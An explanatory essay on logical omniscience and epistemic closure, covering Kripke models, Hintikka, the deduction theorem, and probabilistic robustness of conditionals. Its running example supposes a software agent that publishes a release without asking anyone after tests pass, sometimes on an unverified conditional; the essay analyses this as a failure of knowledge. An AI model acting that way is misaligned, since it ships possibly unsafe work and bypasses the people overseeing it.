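# Logical omniscience, bounded reasoning, and AI systems that act on unverified conditionals

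## What is logical omniscience?

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. No person or machine has it, because drawing consequences takes time and memory. Yet the standard account of knowledge in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what agents know and believe, implies that every agent has it. An agent here is anything that holds information and can act on it, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists all use this account, and they call the gap between the agents it describes and real agents "the problem of logical omniscience".

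A software agent that maintains a program might edit the code, run automated tests and, when the tests pass, publish the new version without asking anyone. It relies on a conditional, or if–then claim: if the tests pass, the release is safe. "The tests pass" is the antecedent and "the release is safe" is the consequent. Once the tests have passed, whether the agent knows that the release is safe depends on whether it knows the conditional or merely acts on it. Explaining that difference requires a definition of knowledge.

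### Knowledge as the elimination of possibilities

The standard definition works by ruling things out. A possible world, in the technical sense, is one complete way things could be, as far as the sentences under discussion go. An agent's information excludes some worlds and leaves others open. Logicians describe the open ones as the worlds that the agent "considers possible", though the phrase does not imply that the agent has thought about them, only that nothing in its information excludes them. Write KA for "the agent knows that A". Then:

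KA is true in a world w if and only if A is true in every world that the agent considers possible in w.

The usual formal setting for this definition is a Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), such a model has three parts: a set of worlds, a list of the simple sentences true in each world, and a relation that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. The release example needs only four worlds.

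| World | The tests pass | The release is safe | If the tests pass, the release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true |
| w2 | true | false | false |
| w3 | false | true | true |
| w4 | false | false | true |

In the last column, the if–then claim is a material conditional, A → B, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore false only in w2, so knowing the conditional means having information that rules out w2.

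Suppose w1 is the actual world, and the agent has established the conditional but has not yet run the tests. Worlds w1, w3 and w4 remain open. The conditional is true in all three, so the agent knows it. The agent does not know that the tests pass, because they fail in w3, or that the release is safe, because it is unsafe in w4. The test results then exclude w3 and w4, leaving only w1. The release is safe in w1, so the agent now knows that it is safe.

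A second agent runs the same tests but has never established the conditional. When the tests pass, w1 and w2 both remain possible given what it knows. It knows that the tests pass, but it doesn't know that the conditional is true or that the release is safe, since both claims are false in w2. If it publishes anyway, it acts on an unverified conditional. The release will be safe because w1 is the actual world, but the agent would have had the same information in w2.

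The encyclopedia's example has the same structure. Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see, which may also contain a dog that never barks. She knows the hen is there but not whether the dog is. She also knows that she doesn't know about the dog, because two worlds are open to her, one with the dog and one without, and the same two are open to her in each. By the same reasoning, the second agent knows that it does not know the release is safe, which is more self-knowledge than most software has.

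### Two principles and their proofs

Two general principles follow from the definition. The first is the distribution axiom: whoever knows a conditional and its antecedent knows its consequent.

K(A → B) → (KA → KB)

To prove it, suppose that K(A → B) and KA are both true in some world w.

1. Pick any world v that the agent considers possible in w.
2. A → B is true in v, because the agent knows A → B.
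3. A is true in v, because the agent knows A.
4. A material conditional with a true antecedent is true only if its consequent is true, so B is true in v.
5. Since v could have been any of the open worlds, B is true in all of them, which is what KB means.

The second principle is the rule of necessitation: if A is a theorem of the logic, so is KA. A theorem is a sentence derivable from the logic's axioms by its rules. In the basic logic of this kind, the theorems are exactly the valid sentences, those true in every world of every model, so it is enough to show that KA is valid whenever A is. Suppose A is valid, and take any world in any model. The worlds the agent considers possible there belong to the same model, so A is true in all of them and the agent knows A. Since this holds for every world in every model, KA is valid too.

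Neither proof depends on which worlds the agent considers possible. This matters because logicians adjust the relation between worlds to suit their idea of knowledge. To ensure that whatever is known is true, they require the actual world to be among those the agent considers possible. To ensure that agents who know something also know that they know it, they impose a different requirement. They can add or drop each requirement separately, but distribution holds in every Kripke model, whatever the relation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who uses these models for knowledge therefore has to accept distribution.

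Distribution and necessitation each look modest alone, but the problem comes from combining them without limit. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, describe distribution as the ability to carry out detachment, which means inferring B from A → B and A. They describe necessitation as the ability to recognise the valid facts of the theory. One might expect both abilities of any rational reasoner.

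### From the two principles to omniscience

Necessitation gives half of logical omniscience, because it implies that the agent knows every theorem, however long. To derive the other half, suppose that the agent knows A and that B follows logically from A, so that A → B is a theorem.

1. K(A → B), by necessitation.
2. K(A → B) → (KA → KB), by distribution.
3. KA → KB, by detachment from the first two lines.
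4. KB, by detachment again, because the agent knows A.

With several premises the argument only gets longer. If B follows from A and C together, then A → (C → B) is a theorem, and two rounds of the same steps lead from KA and KC to KB. (Logicians distinguish several strengths of this closure, according to what "follows" means.)

The definition leads to the same result without any axioms. If B follows from A, B is true in every world where A is true. When an agent knows A, A is true in every world open to it, so B is too, and the agent knows B. The model represents the agent's knowledge only as a set of worlds. It doesn't record how the information was worded or how many steps separate a premise from a conclusion, so the agent knows every consequence of A, whether deriving it takes one step or a million.

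Suppose the release agent is logically omniscient and knows the full text of the program, the definition of the programming language and a precise statement of what counts as safe. If those facts settle whether the release is safe, the agent already knows the answer and has no reason to run a test. It would need tests only for matters those facts leave open, such as whether the machine is faulty. Programmers test their code largely because they cannot see everything that follows from it.

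Necessitation applies only to theorems, which are true in every world, and not to sentences that merely happen to be true in the actual one. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, write the rule in its usual form, "From φ infer Kφ", which can be misread as allowing a step from any truth to knowledge of it. The formula A → KA is not valid, and the four-world model contains a counterexample. Before the first agent runs its tests, "the tests pass" is true in w1, the actual world, but the agent has not ruled out w3 and so does not know that they pass. If A → KA were an axiom, then together with the principle that whatever is known is true, it would make "A" and "the agent knows A" equivalent. Every agent would know every fact about the world, including the results of tests that nobody had run.

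The conditional "if the tests pass, the release is safe" is not a theorem either, because it is false in w2, so necessitation does not imply that the agent knows it. A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, but it can still have no idea whether its tests are any good.

### Belief

Belief works the same way, with one change. BA, "the agent believes that A", is true when A is true in all the worlds compatible with what the agent believes. The actual world must be among the worlds that an agent's knowledge leaves open, which is why nobody can know a falsehood, but it need not be among those that the agent's beliefs leave open. For example, the agent might wrongly dismiss w2 when w2 is actual. When the tests pass, w1 is then the only world its beliefs leave open, so it mistakenly believes that the release is safe.

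Neither proof used the requirement that what an agent knows must be true, so distribution and necessitation hold for B as they do for K, and the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, including the false ones. Logicians usually replace truth with the weaker requirement that beliefs be consistent, which in the model means that at least one world stays open. Halpern and Pucella also consider structures without this requirement. An agent with no open worlds counts as knowing everything, including contradictions, because there is no open world where a sentence could fail. Two contradictory beliefs would have this effect, yet people often hold conflicting beliefs without believing everything.

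### Factoring, chess and tic-tac-toe

Factoring shows how far this idealisation is from any real agent. A schoolchild can find the two prime factors of 221, 13 and 17, by trying small primes in turn. The factors of a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes follow from the axioms of arithmetic in the same way. A logically omniscient agent that knows the axioms would therefore know the factors as soon as it saw the number. Artemov and Kuznets, who use this as one of their two standard examples, note that the number itself contains all the information needed, but the computation is beyond both people and computers. Much of modern cryptography relies on this difficulty. Halpern and Pucella point out that anyone analysing a system's security may need to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number, and such attackers cannot be logically omniscient.

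The other example is chess, whose rules fix which moves are legal in every position and which final positions are wins, losses or draws. These rules imply that at least one side has a strategy that never loses, and they also determine what that strategy is. A logically omniscient player who had read the rules would know that strategy, but no human or machine does.

Tic-tac-toe is a smaller game of the same kind. Its non-losing strategies are short enough to memorise, and many people have done so, but some adults still lose. Artemov and Kuznets observe that within the standard framework, the only explanation for such a loss is that the loser is not logically omniscient. This explanation is too coarse because it must also cover everyone who has ever lost at chess. It puts a careless tic-tac-toe player in the same class as a chess grandmaster, although their games demand very different amounts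 of reasoning. Assuming that agents can't take single reasoning steps doesn't fix the problem, since working out what follows from one move in chess is easy, and a player who could do none of this would not be a reasoner at all. But a player who could take such steps without limit would have solved the game.

### Hintikka's system of 1962

The modern formal study of knowledge began with G. H. von Wright in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka gave it an interpretation in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the book from which most later work derives. His leading idea was that ascribing an attitude such as knowledge to someone means dividing the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. He put the idea into words in a later passage, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*.

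Hintikka's system differed a little from the Kripke models that replaced it. It used "model sets" instead of worlds, which are sets of sentences that obey logical rules. For example, a set may contain a conjunction only if it contains both of its parts. Model sets are partial descriptions of a world, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* points out. Each set has alternatives, which describe how things might be for all the agent knows, and every alternative must contain whatever the agent knows. Hintikka accepted that whoever knows something knows that they know it. He rejected the principle that whoever doesn't know something knows that they don't know it, so in his system the second release agent need not know that it lacks knowledge. His reason was that a situation in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to the present one, but the present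 one, where the agent knows less, is not an alternative to that situation.

Logical omniscience results from how Hintikka's test uses alternatives. The statement "she knows that p but does not know that q" passes only if some alternative contains both p and the denial of q. If q follows from p, no consistent description contains both, so the statement fails. Hintikka saw this problem at once and wrote that it is wrong to infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q".

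Hintikka kept the rules and reinterpreted what they exclude. On his reading, a person who knows the premises and denies knowing the conclusion is "indefensible" rather than inconsistent, because they could not reasonably go on denying it if shown an argument they would accept. Following earlier critics, Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that this reply is circular once made precise.

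By 1975 Hintikka had changed his approach, and he restated the problem as a clash between four claims. Jago sets them out in roughly this form:

1. A person knows A exactly when A is true in every world that is possible for all they know.
2. Some people know something without knowing all that follows from it.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that is possible for all someone knows is logically possible.

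These claims cannot all be true. Suppose someone knows A but not B, where B follows from A. By the first claim, A is true and B is false in some world that is possible for all they know. By the fourth, that world is logically possible. But A → B is a logical truth, so by the third claim it is true in that world, and B cannot be false there. Hintikka thought the second claim was beyond dispute, since people do miss consequences, so he gave up the fourth. He argued that a reasoner who cannot follow every consequence has to consider situations that look possible but contain contradictions nobody has found yet.

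## Does knowing that A implies B require a tautology or a proof?

An agent can know that A implies B without having a proof, even when B can't be proved from A by logic alone. For example, the first release agent knows that if the tests pass, the release is safe. Logic doesn't guarantee this, because in w2 the tests pass and the release is unsafe. Anyone who finds this odd is probably taking "implies" in a stronger sense than the definition of knowledge requires. People use "implies" for at least five different claims.

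| Claim | In symbols | What makes it so |
|---|---|---|
| The conditional is true | A → B | In the actual world, A is false or B is true |
| It is a tautology, or more broadly valid | ⊨ A → B | It is true on every assignment of truth values (tautology), or in every world of every model (valid) |
| It is derivable | ⊢ A → B | A proof leads to it from the axioms by the rules |
| The agent knows it | K(A → B) | No world open to the agent has A true and B false |
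| The agent knows that it is derivable | K(⊢ A → B) | The agent knows that such a proof exists |

The last line of symbols is shorthand, since the basic logic of knowledge has no symbol for its own proofs.

Tautologies are only some of the valid sentences. The distribution axiom, K(A → B) → (KA → KB), is valid because it is true in every world of every Kripke model. It is not a tautology, because a truth table assigns values to K(A → B), KA and KB independently, and the axiom is false when the first two are true and the third is false.

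Truth is the weakest of the five claims. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, each of the other four guarantees that the conditional is true, but its truth doesn't guarantee any of them. For example, the second release agent relies on a conditional that is true in the actual world, but the agent doesn't know that it's true.

### Knowing a conditional that is not a tautology

Let A be "the tests pass" and B "the release is safe". Before the first agent runs its tests, its information already excludes w2, so K(A → B) holds, although the agent doesn't yet know whether A or B is true. The conditional is not a tautology, because w2 makes A true and B false, and it is not derivable in the basic logic either, because everything derivable there is valid. (An agent also knows A → B whenever it knows that A is false, though such a conditional is of little use for reaching B.)

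The definition requires information that excludes w2, but that information can come from any source. Someone who has traced the wiring in a house knows by observation that if this switch is up, the hall light has power. A traveller who reads the timetable knows by testimony that if today is Sunday, the last train leaves at nine. Neither person has a proof, and neither conditional is a tautology. The definition is still stricter than everyday speech. If a hundred past releases passed their tests and turned out safe, many people would say they know the conditional. In the model, that record isn't enough for knowledge, because it makes w2 unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

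Testimony can also make the last claim in the table true of someone. Fermat's Last Theorem is the conditional that if n is a whole number greater than 2, then no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. It was true and derivable for centuries before anyone knew it, and as Artemov and Kuznets remark, just stating it helped no one to know it. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. A newspaper reader can now know both the theorem and that it has a proof, without being able to follow any of that proof. Artemov and Kuznets mention a more extreme case, the four colour theorem, for which the proof-checking program Coq produced a proof as a single formal expression. A computer can reconstruct the proof from that expression and check it, but a human probably can't do either.

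### Failing to know a tautology

In a Kripke model, every agent knows every tautology, but real people fail to know many of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* points out that a complicated theorem of logic follows from anything, including the fact that grass is green. Someone who knows that grass is green may be unable to understand the theorem, let alone believe it.

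Someone may not know even a short tautology because they lack a concept it uses. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England (who died in 1702) could judge whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. He therefore did not know that England either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with France, although this is a tautology of the form "q or not q". Kubyshkina and Petrolo don't claim that he would have failed to see that the formula was true if someone had shown it to him, only that he was in no position to start reasoning about it. Their models assign each sentence a topic, and in two of their three systems an agent counts as ignorant of any sentence whose topic it has not grasped. These two systems explain William III's ignorance but not ignorance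 due to long proofs, because an agent that grasps a theorem's topic is never ignorant of the theorem, however hard it is to prove.

Other models can represent any failure of this sort. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem which implies that for every finite list of sentences, some model contains an agent that knows exactly the sentences on the list. The simplest such model stores the list and defines "known" as "listed". If the list omits "q or not q", the agent doesn't know it. An agent can also know "A and B" but not A, which makes it hard to recognise as a reasoner of any kind.

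### Six forms of omniscience

An agent can fall short of omniscience in many ways, so it helps to split omniscience into parts. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues distinguish six main forms in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), which Artemov and Kuznets write in symbols. In the table, A ⊢ B means that B can be derived with A as a premise, and the double arrow means that whenever the left side holds, so does the right.

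| Form | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid formulas | ⊢ A ⟹ ⊢ KA |
| Closure under logical implication | A ⊢ B ⟹ ⊢ KA → KB |
| Closure under logical equivalence | A ⊢ B and B ⊢ A ⟹ ⊢ KA → KB |
| Closure under valid implication | ⊢ A → B ⟹ ⊢ KA → KB |
| Closure under material implication | ⊢ (K(A → B) and KA) → KB |
| Closure under conjunction | ⊢ (KA and KB) → K(A and B) |

Closure under valid implication and closure under material implication are easy to confuse because both use a conditional to get from KA to KB. Under valid implication, if A → B is derivable, an agent that knows A also knows B, even if it has never considered whether A leads to B. Under material implication, which is the distribution axiom in another notation, the agent itself must know A → B, but the conditional need not be derivable. The release conditional isn't derivable, so closure under valid implication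 doesn't apply to it. By closure under material implication, the first agent learns that the release is safe, but the second agent can't because it doesn't know A → B.

An agent can satisfy either principle without the other. An agent that knows only the sentence p trivially satisfies closure under material implication, since it knows no conditionals. But it violates closure under valid implication, because p → (p or q) is a tautology and the agent doesn't know "p or q".

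For the opposite case, suppose "knowing" a sentence meant giving it a probability of at least 90%. If A → B is valid, B is at least as probable as A, so closure under valid implication holds. Let "A and B" have probability 80%, "A and not B" 10%, and "neither" 10%. Then A has probability 90%, and so does A → B, which is false only when A is true and B is false. B has probability 80%, so the agent "knows" the conditional and its antecedent but not its consequent.

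Artemov and Kuznets distinguish the first four forms from the last two. The first four require the agent to benefit from facts about validity that it may have no means of recognising. The last two each require a single simple step, which it is natural to expect any rational agent to take. They add that if there were a fast method for deciding which sentences are valid, the difference would be one of degree, since the last two forms would take one step and the others a definite but possibly long computation.

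### The deduction theorem and background premises

Closure under logical implication and closure under valid implication look like one principle written twice, with A ⊢ B in one and ⊢ A → B in the other. The deduction theorem connects the two notations. Where Γ is any set of premises, it states:

If Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A → B.

By the deduction theorem, one can prove a conditional by assuming its antecedent and deriving its consequent. Conversely, if the conditional is provable, one can derive its consequent from its antecedent by detachment. *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?* (Hakli and Negri, 2010) credits Jacques Herbrand with the first proof of a version of the theorem, in his thesis of 1929–30, and Paul Bernays with naming it in 1934.

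The proof rewrites a derivation line by line, replacing each line C with A → C. If C is an axiom or a member of Γ, A → C follows from C. If C is A itself, the new line is the tautology A → A. If the old derivation obtained D by detachment from C → D and C, the new derivation contains A → (C → D) and A → C, and A → D follows from these.

In the logic of knowledge, a line obtained by applying necessitation to a premise can block the rewriting. If A is a premise and necessitation gives KA, the deduction theorem would yield A → KA, which is not valid. Fagin and colleagues, among others, concluded that the deduction theorem fails for these logics. Hakli and Negri instead attribute the problem to how derivation is understood. Necessitation is safe for theorems, but a premise may just happen to be true, such as "it is raining", so the rule must not apply to a line that depends on a premise. With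 that restriction, the deduction theorem holds in its usual form.

Their restriction also makes closure under logical implication and closure under valid implication, two of the six on the list, the same principle. If necessitation applied to premises, KA would be derivable from A, and closure under logical implication would then yield KA → KKA, meaning that whoever knows A knows that they know it. The basic logic doesn't contain this principle, so those who want it have to add it as an axiom.

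The deduction theorem also shows what it means to "prove" the release conditional. Take two background premises:

1. If the tests pass, the program gives the right output for every input.
2. If the program gives the right output for every input, the release is safe.

If we assume that the tests pass, we can conclude by detachment from the first premise that the output is right for every input, and from the second that the release is safe. By the deduction theorem, "if the tests pass, the release is safe" is therefore derivable from the two premises. Logic alone yields only a longer conditional, with both premises added to the "if" part. An agent that knows this longer conditional knows the short one only if it also knows the premises, and necessitation doesn't supply them.

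The first premise is false for most programs, because the tests try only some of the possible inputs. The derivation is still valid if the premise is false, but it then gives no reason to think that the conditional is true. So when someone claims to have proved that a release is safe if its tests pass, it is natural to ask which premises they used.

### Where validity and derivability part

In the basic logic of knowledge, the valid sentences are exactly the derivable ones, so the second and third of the five claims apply to the same conditionals. Arithmetic breaks this match if "valid" means true of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in its modern form, applies to any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list. Some sentence about the natural numbers is true but not derivable from those axioms. (The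 sentence is false in some other structure that satisfies the same axioms, which is why it doesn't follow from them.)

Let G be the Gödel sentence for the usual axioms. The conditional "if 2 + 2 = 4, then G" is true but can't be derived from those axioms. A mathematician can still know it, because "if these axioms are consistent, then G" can be derived from them. If she knows on other grounds that the axioms are consistent, she can infer G, and the first conditional follows from G.

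Richer logics of knowledge also have a gap between validity and provability. Fagin and colleagues consider two or more agents who never forget anything, in a language that can express the passage of time and common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). No set of axioms that a program can list is complete for this logic. With such a set, a program could list all the valid sentences by generating every proof in turn, but no program can list them all. An agent in such a model still knows every valid sentence, because each is true in all its open worlds. So for any axioms a program can list, the agent knows valid sentences that nobody could derive from them.

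### How small steps add up to omniscience

An agent knows every theorem of propositional logic if it knows every axiom and always detaches, meaning that it knows B whenever it knows A → B and A. In the usual axiom systems, detachment is the only rule, so each line of a proof is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines by detachment. By induction on the number of lines, the agent knows every line of the proof, including the theorem it ends with.

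1. A proof with one line consists of an axiom, which the agent knows.
2. Suppose that the agent knows the last line of every proof with fewer than n lines, and take any proof with n lines. Call its last line B.
3. If B is an axiom, the agent knows it.
4. Otherwise, B follows from two earlier lines, A → B and A. Cutting the proof off after either of these leaves a shorter proof that ends with it, so the agent knows both.
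5. Since the agent always detaches, it knows B.

If the agent also knows some ordinary facts, we can add them as lines in the proof, and the same argument shows that the agent knows everything derivable from them. The logic of knowledge itself has necessitation as a second rule. We can drop that rule if we take as axioms all the old ones with any number of Ks in front, and detachment is then the only rule needed.

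A beginner in logic could do every step in this argument. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that it is fruitless to look for a kind of inference that separates rational agents from omniscient ones, since any long inference consists of simple steps. To avoid omniscience, an agent has to lack some axiom or fail to make some detachment. The agent that knows only p is not omniscient because it knows no axioms.

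Real reasoners mostly avoid logical omniscience by not meeting the second condition, "always detaches", and this need not be because any particular step is too hard for them. The condition can mean that the agent can take the next step when the premises are in front of it, which is true of many people. The induction requires the stronger condition that the agent has already taken every such step. A person who can make one detachment a second has made at most 3,600 after an hour.

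### Closure under competent deduction

Many philosophers account for this difference by restricting the closure principle to conclusions people have drawn. In the usual version, which comes from John Hawthorne, if someone knows P, competently deduces Q from it, comes to believe Q for that reason and still knows P throughout, then they know Q. Alspector-Kelly compares this version with its older rivals in *Epistemic Closure*. Wright (2022), in *Closure and Transmission Again*, notes how far it departs from what logicians mean by "closure", which depends on what follows and not on whether anyone has noticed.

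Two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy support the stricter principle. In the first, a woman knows that she has ten fingers. She also knows the conditional "if I have ten fingers, I don't have a prime number of them", but she never combines the two. She has no belief about whether the number is prime, so she can hardly know that it isn't. This counts against closure under material implication as well as the stronger forms. In the second, a woman knows that she starts a new job today. She believes that she will either start a new job or meet a handsome stranger, but only because her astrologer told her so. Her belief follows from what she knows, but her grounds for it are worthless. Hawthorne's principle handles both cases, because neither woman deduced the conclusion. It also stops the induction, since nobody knows a theorem with a million-line proof until they have worked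 through the lines or learned of the theorem in some other way.

An agent can know "A implies B" without having deduced B from A. The first release agent can't deduce "the release is safe" from "the tests pass" alone, but it has a second premise, "if the tests pass, the release is safe", and the two together entail the conclusion. Detachment is itself a competent deduction, with the conditional as a premise. The stricter principle governs only how the agent gets from its premises to B, so the agent may have learned A → B from a test engineer. The same goes for somebody who has only a logician's word that P entails Q. Alspector-Kelly holds that such a person may not "see" why Q follows, and so his single-premise principle doesn't cover them. They can still add "if P, then Q" to what they know and detach.

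This defence relies on closure for several premises, which is more open to doubt than closure for one. If we can know a claim despite a small chance of error, those chances accumulate as we combine claims. A thousand independent claims, each 99.9% certain, have only about a 37% chance of all being true. The problem is therefore greater for a long chain of conditionals than for a single detachment, which uses only two premises.

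Alspector-Kelly also objects to the reference to time. A reasoner might lose track, midway through the inference, of why Q follows from P and end up believing Q out of wishful thinking. Noticing that P implies Q also sometimes leads people to give up P instead of accepting Q, as when an engineer deduces that a release must be safe and then watches it crash. He therefore prefers a principle about a single moment, on which anyone who knows P, and believes Q because P implies it, knows Q.

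Some philosophers state closure in terms of what a person could know. Holliday (2012) asks whether people who know some facts could know any consequence of them without investigating the world further. This fits the woman with ten fingers, who doesn't need to look at her hands again. But if each single step from what people could know leads to something else they could know, then by the same induction as before they could know every theorem, including those with proofs too long for anyone to read. "Could know" then has to mean "could know given unlimited time".

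A different objection to closure would stand even if everyone deduced perfectly. Fred Dretske imagined a zoo visitor who sees a zebra and knows by its looks that it is one. Being a zebra entails not being a mule painted to look like one, so the visitor can correctly deduce that the animal is not a painted mule. But a painted mule would look the same, so Dretske denied that the visitor knows the animal isn't one, and concluded that closure fails here.

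Alspector-Kelly shows that anyone who makes that denial must also reject either the step from P to "P or Q" or the step between logically equivalent sentences. From "it is a zebra" the visitor can deduce "it is a zebra or it is not a painted mule". Since no zebra is a mule, this sentence is logically equivalent to "it is not a painted mule". Dretske accepted both steps, so his theory as he wrote it is inconsistent.

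## When does a known conditional justify its conclusion?

A known conditional justifies its conclusion only if the agent still knows the conditional after learning its antecedent. That depends on the agent's grounds for the conditional. To know "if the tests pass, the release is safe" as a material conditional, an agent only has to rule out w2, the world where the tests pass and the release is unsafe. It can rule out w2 in three ways.

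| Route to A → B | What the agent knows | Worlds left open |
|---|---|---|
| Through a link between A and B | The tests catch every fault that would make a release unsafe | w1, w3, w4 |
| Through the consequent | The release is safe | w1, w3 |
| Through the falsity of the antecedent | The tests will fail | w3, w4 |

An agent that knows the link between passing tests and a safe release learns that the release is safe when the tests pass, because w1 is then the only possibility left. If an agent already knows that the release is safe, inferring this from the conditional tells it nothing new.

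An agent that knows the tests will fail, perhaps because the code doesn't compile, knows A → B for a reason unrelated to safety. For the same reason, it also knows "if the tests pass, the release is unsafe". It will never draw a conclusion from either conditional, because the tests will fail. The danger arises when the agent is confident, but doesn't know, that the tests will fail. They may then pass, and when the agent learns this, it loses its only reason to believe A → B.

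### A conditional with probability 0.982

Suppose the release is a rough draft full of known bugs, and the agent thinks the tests have a 0.02 chance of passing. If they do pass, the likeliest explanation is that the test runner skipped most of them, so a release that passes has only a 0.1 chance of being safe. Then:

P(A and not B) = 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

P(A → B) = 1 − 0.018 = 0.982

P(B given A) = 0.1

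Passing tests rule out w3 and w4. Of the remaining 0.02, w1 has 0.002 and w2 has 0.018, which rescale to 0.1 and 0.9. Of these two worlds, the conditional is true only in w1, so its probability falls from 0.982 to 0.1. If the agent had stored the conditional as a fact because it was 98.2% certain, and then inferred its conclusion from the test result, it would publish a release with a 90% chance of being unsafe.

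Once A is certain, A → B is true exactly when B is, so P(A → B given A) equals P(B given A). Learning A therefore lowers the probability of A → B by P(not A) × P(not B given A), which here is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. The drop is large when A is improbable and B is unlikely given A. *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* credits Ernest Adams with an example in which "A or C" is highly probable but "if not A, C" is not.

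None of this refutes the distribution axiom, K(A → B) → (KA → KB), which concerns what an agent knows at a single moment. Before the tests run, the agent may have good enough grounds for the conditional, but it doesn't know that the tests pass. Afterwards it knows that they pass but no longer has grounds for the conditional. At no moment does it know both and fail to know that the release is safe. (The earlier example in which "knowing" meant having a probability of at least 90% did violate the axiom, because all its probabilities belonged to one moment.)

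### Robustness

In *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, Jackson (1979) introduced a condition, robustness, that separates useful conditionals from useless ones. A claim is robust with respect to some information when its probability and its probability given that information are close to each other and both high. The draft's conditional is not robust with respect to its antecedent, because its probability is 0.982 but only 0.1 given the antecedent. A material conditional is always at least as probable as its consequent given its antecedent, so it is robust with respect to its antecedent whenever that conditional probability is high enough.

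Jackson used robustness to defend the view that the ordinary "if" has the same truth conditions as the material conditional. The obvious objection is that people refuse to assert many conditionals whose antecedents they think false. Jackson replied that a speaker who says "if A, then B" also signals that the claim is robust with respect to A. For example, the sun will almost certainly not vanish in the next ten minutes, so two material conditionals are almost certain: if it does vanish in that time, the earth will be dark in about eighteen minutes, and if it does vanish in that time, the earth will not be dark in about eighteen minutes. People assert only the first, because it would still be probable if they learned that the sun was about to vanish.

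When a conditional is known through its consequent, learning the antecedent may or may not remove the grounds for believing the consequent. Jackson, writing before the 1980 American election, imagined someone convinced that Carter would win whether or not Reagan ran. Learning that Reagan was running would leave that person's grounds for expecting a Carter win intact. "If the history books are wrong, Caesar defeated Pompey in 48 BC" also has a very probable consequent, but anyone who learned that the books were wrong would lose their reason to believe it. Hewson and Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Indicative Conditionals and Epistemic Luminosity*, discuss the stranger conditional "If I don't know that Padua is in Italy, then Padua is in Italy." If this is a material conditional, anyone who knows that Padua is in Italy can also know the conditional.

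A hearer often can't tell what grounds a speaker has. Jackson takes an example from David Lewis, in which two people are gathering mushrooms. One wants a delicious mushroom for himself and tells the other, "You won't eat that one and live." He expects the warning to work, so he thinks it probable that she won't eat it, and therefore that his sentence is true. The hearer reasons that if she eats the mushroom, she will die. Her argument is valid, and each premise could be highly probable, but not all of them together. If she ate the mushroom, the speaker would withdraw his claim.

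A software agent that takes "if the tests pass, the release is safe" from a colleague's notes is in the hearer's position. The colleague may have studied the tests or simply expected them to fail.

### From "or" to "if"

The ordinary "if" seems to demand more than the material conditional, but people readily infer an ordinary conditional from a material one. Stalnaker's *Indicative Conditionals* (1975) starts with an example: either the butler or the gardener did it, so if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. If this inference is valid, the ordinary "if" is equivalent to the material conditional, and it is also valid to make absurd inferences, such as concluding from "the butler did it" alone that if he didn't, the gardener did.

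Stalnaker concluded that the inference is reasonable but not valid. On his theory, "if A, then B" is true when B is true in the closest world where A is true, roughly the one that differs least from the actual world. As Hewson and Kirkpatrick explain, he added that if A is true in some world still open in the conversation, the closest world where A is true must also be open. If what an agent knows determines which worlds are open, an agent that knows the link has w1, w3 and w4 open. The tests pass only in w1, and the release is safe there, so the agent also knows the ordinary conditional. For an agent that knows the tests will fail, only w3 and w4 are open. The closest world where the tests pass is then not open and may be w2, so the agent can know the material conditional without knowing the ordinary one.

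This suggests the general principle that if A is still open, knowing A → B puts someone in a position to know "if A, then B". Holguín (2019), in *Indicative Conditionals Without Iterative Epistemology*, argues that this widely accepted principle conflicts with Timothy Williamson's popular account of imprecise knowledge. In Holguín's example, a man sees a distant tree that is 100 feet tall, but can tell only that it is between 90 and 110 feet. On Williamson's account, if the tree were 101 feet tall, he could tell only that it was between 91 and 111 feet. He can't tell whether the tree is 100 or 101 feet tall.

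Let A be "the tree is either 90 or 111 feet tall". The conflict then takes three steps.

1. The tree is 100 feet tall, so the man can rule out 111 but not 90. He knows the material conditional "if A, it is 90 feet tall". By the principle he can know the ordinary conditional too, so it is true in every world open to him, including the one where the tree is 101 feet tall.
2. In that world he could rule out 90 but not 111. By the same reasoning, "if A, it is 111 feet tall" is true there.
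3. Both ordinary conditionals are therefore true in one world, although A is still possible for all he knows there. But "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" seem incompatible when A might be true.

Holguín suggests replacing the principle with one that requires the agent to know that it knows A → B. The man doesn't meet this requirement, because for all he knows the tree is 101 feet tall, and if it were, he would not know that "if A, it is 90 feet tall". Holguín thinks philosophers should first decide whether knowledge works as Williamson says, and accept or reject the original principle accordingly.

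Philosophers agree less about the truth conditions of conditionals than about the importance of P(B given A). Edgington (2009), in *Conditionals, truth, and assertion*, rejects Jackson's claim that the ordinary "if" is true whenever the material conditional is, but, like Jackson, treats P(B given A) as crucial to understanding "if". On both views, an agent about to detach B should look at this conditional probability, 0.1, rather than the probability of the material conditional, 0.982.

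### Junk knowledge and the dogmatism paradox

Roy Sorensen, in *Dogmatism, Junk Knowledge and Conditionals* (1988), argued that some known conditionals, which he called junk knowledge, can't be used to gain more knowledge by detachment. An agent knows such a conditional until it learns the antecedent, and then has to give the conditional up.

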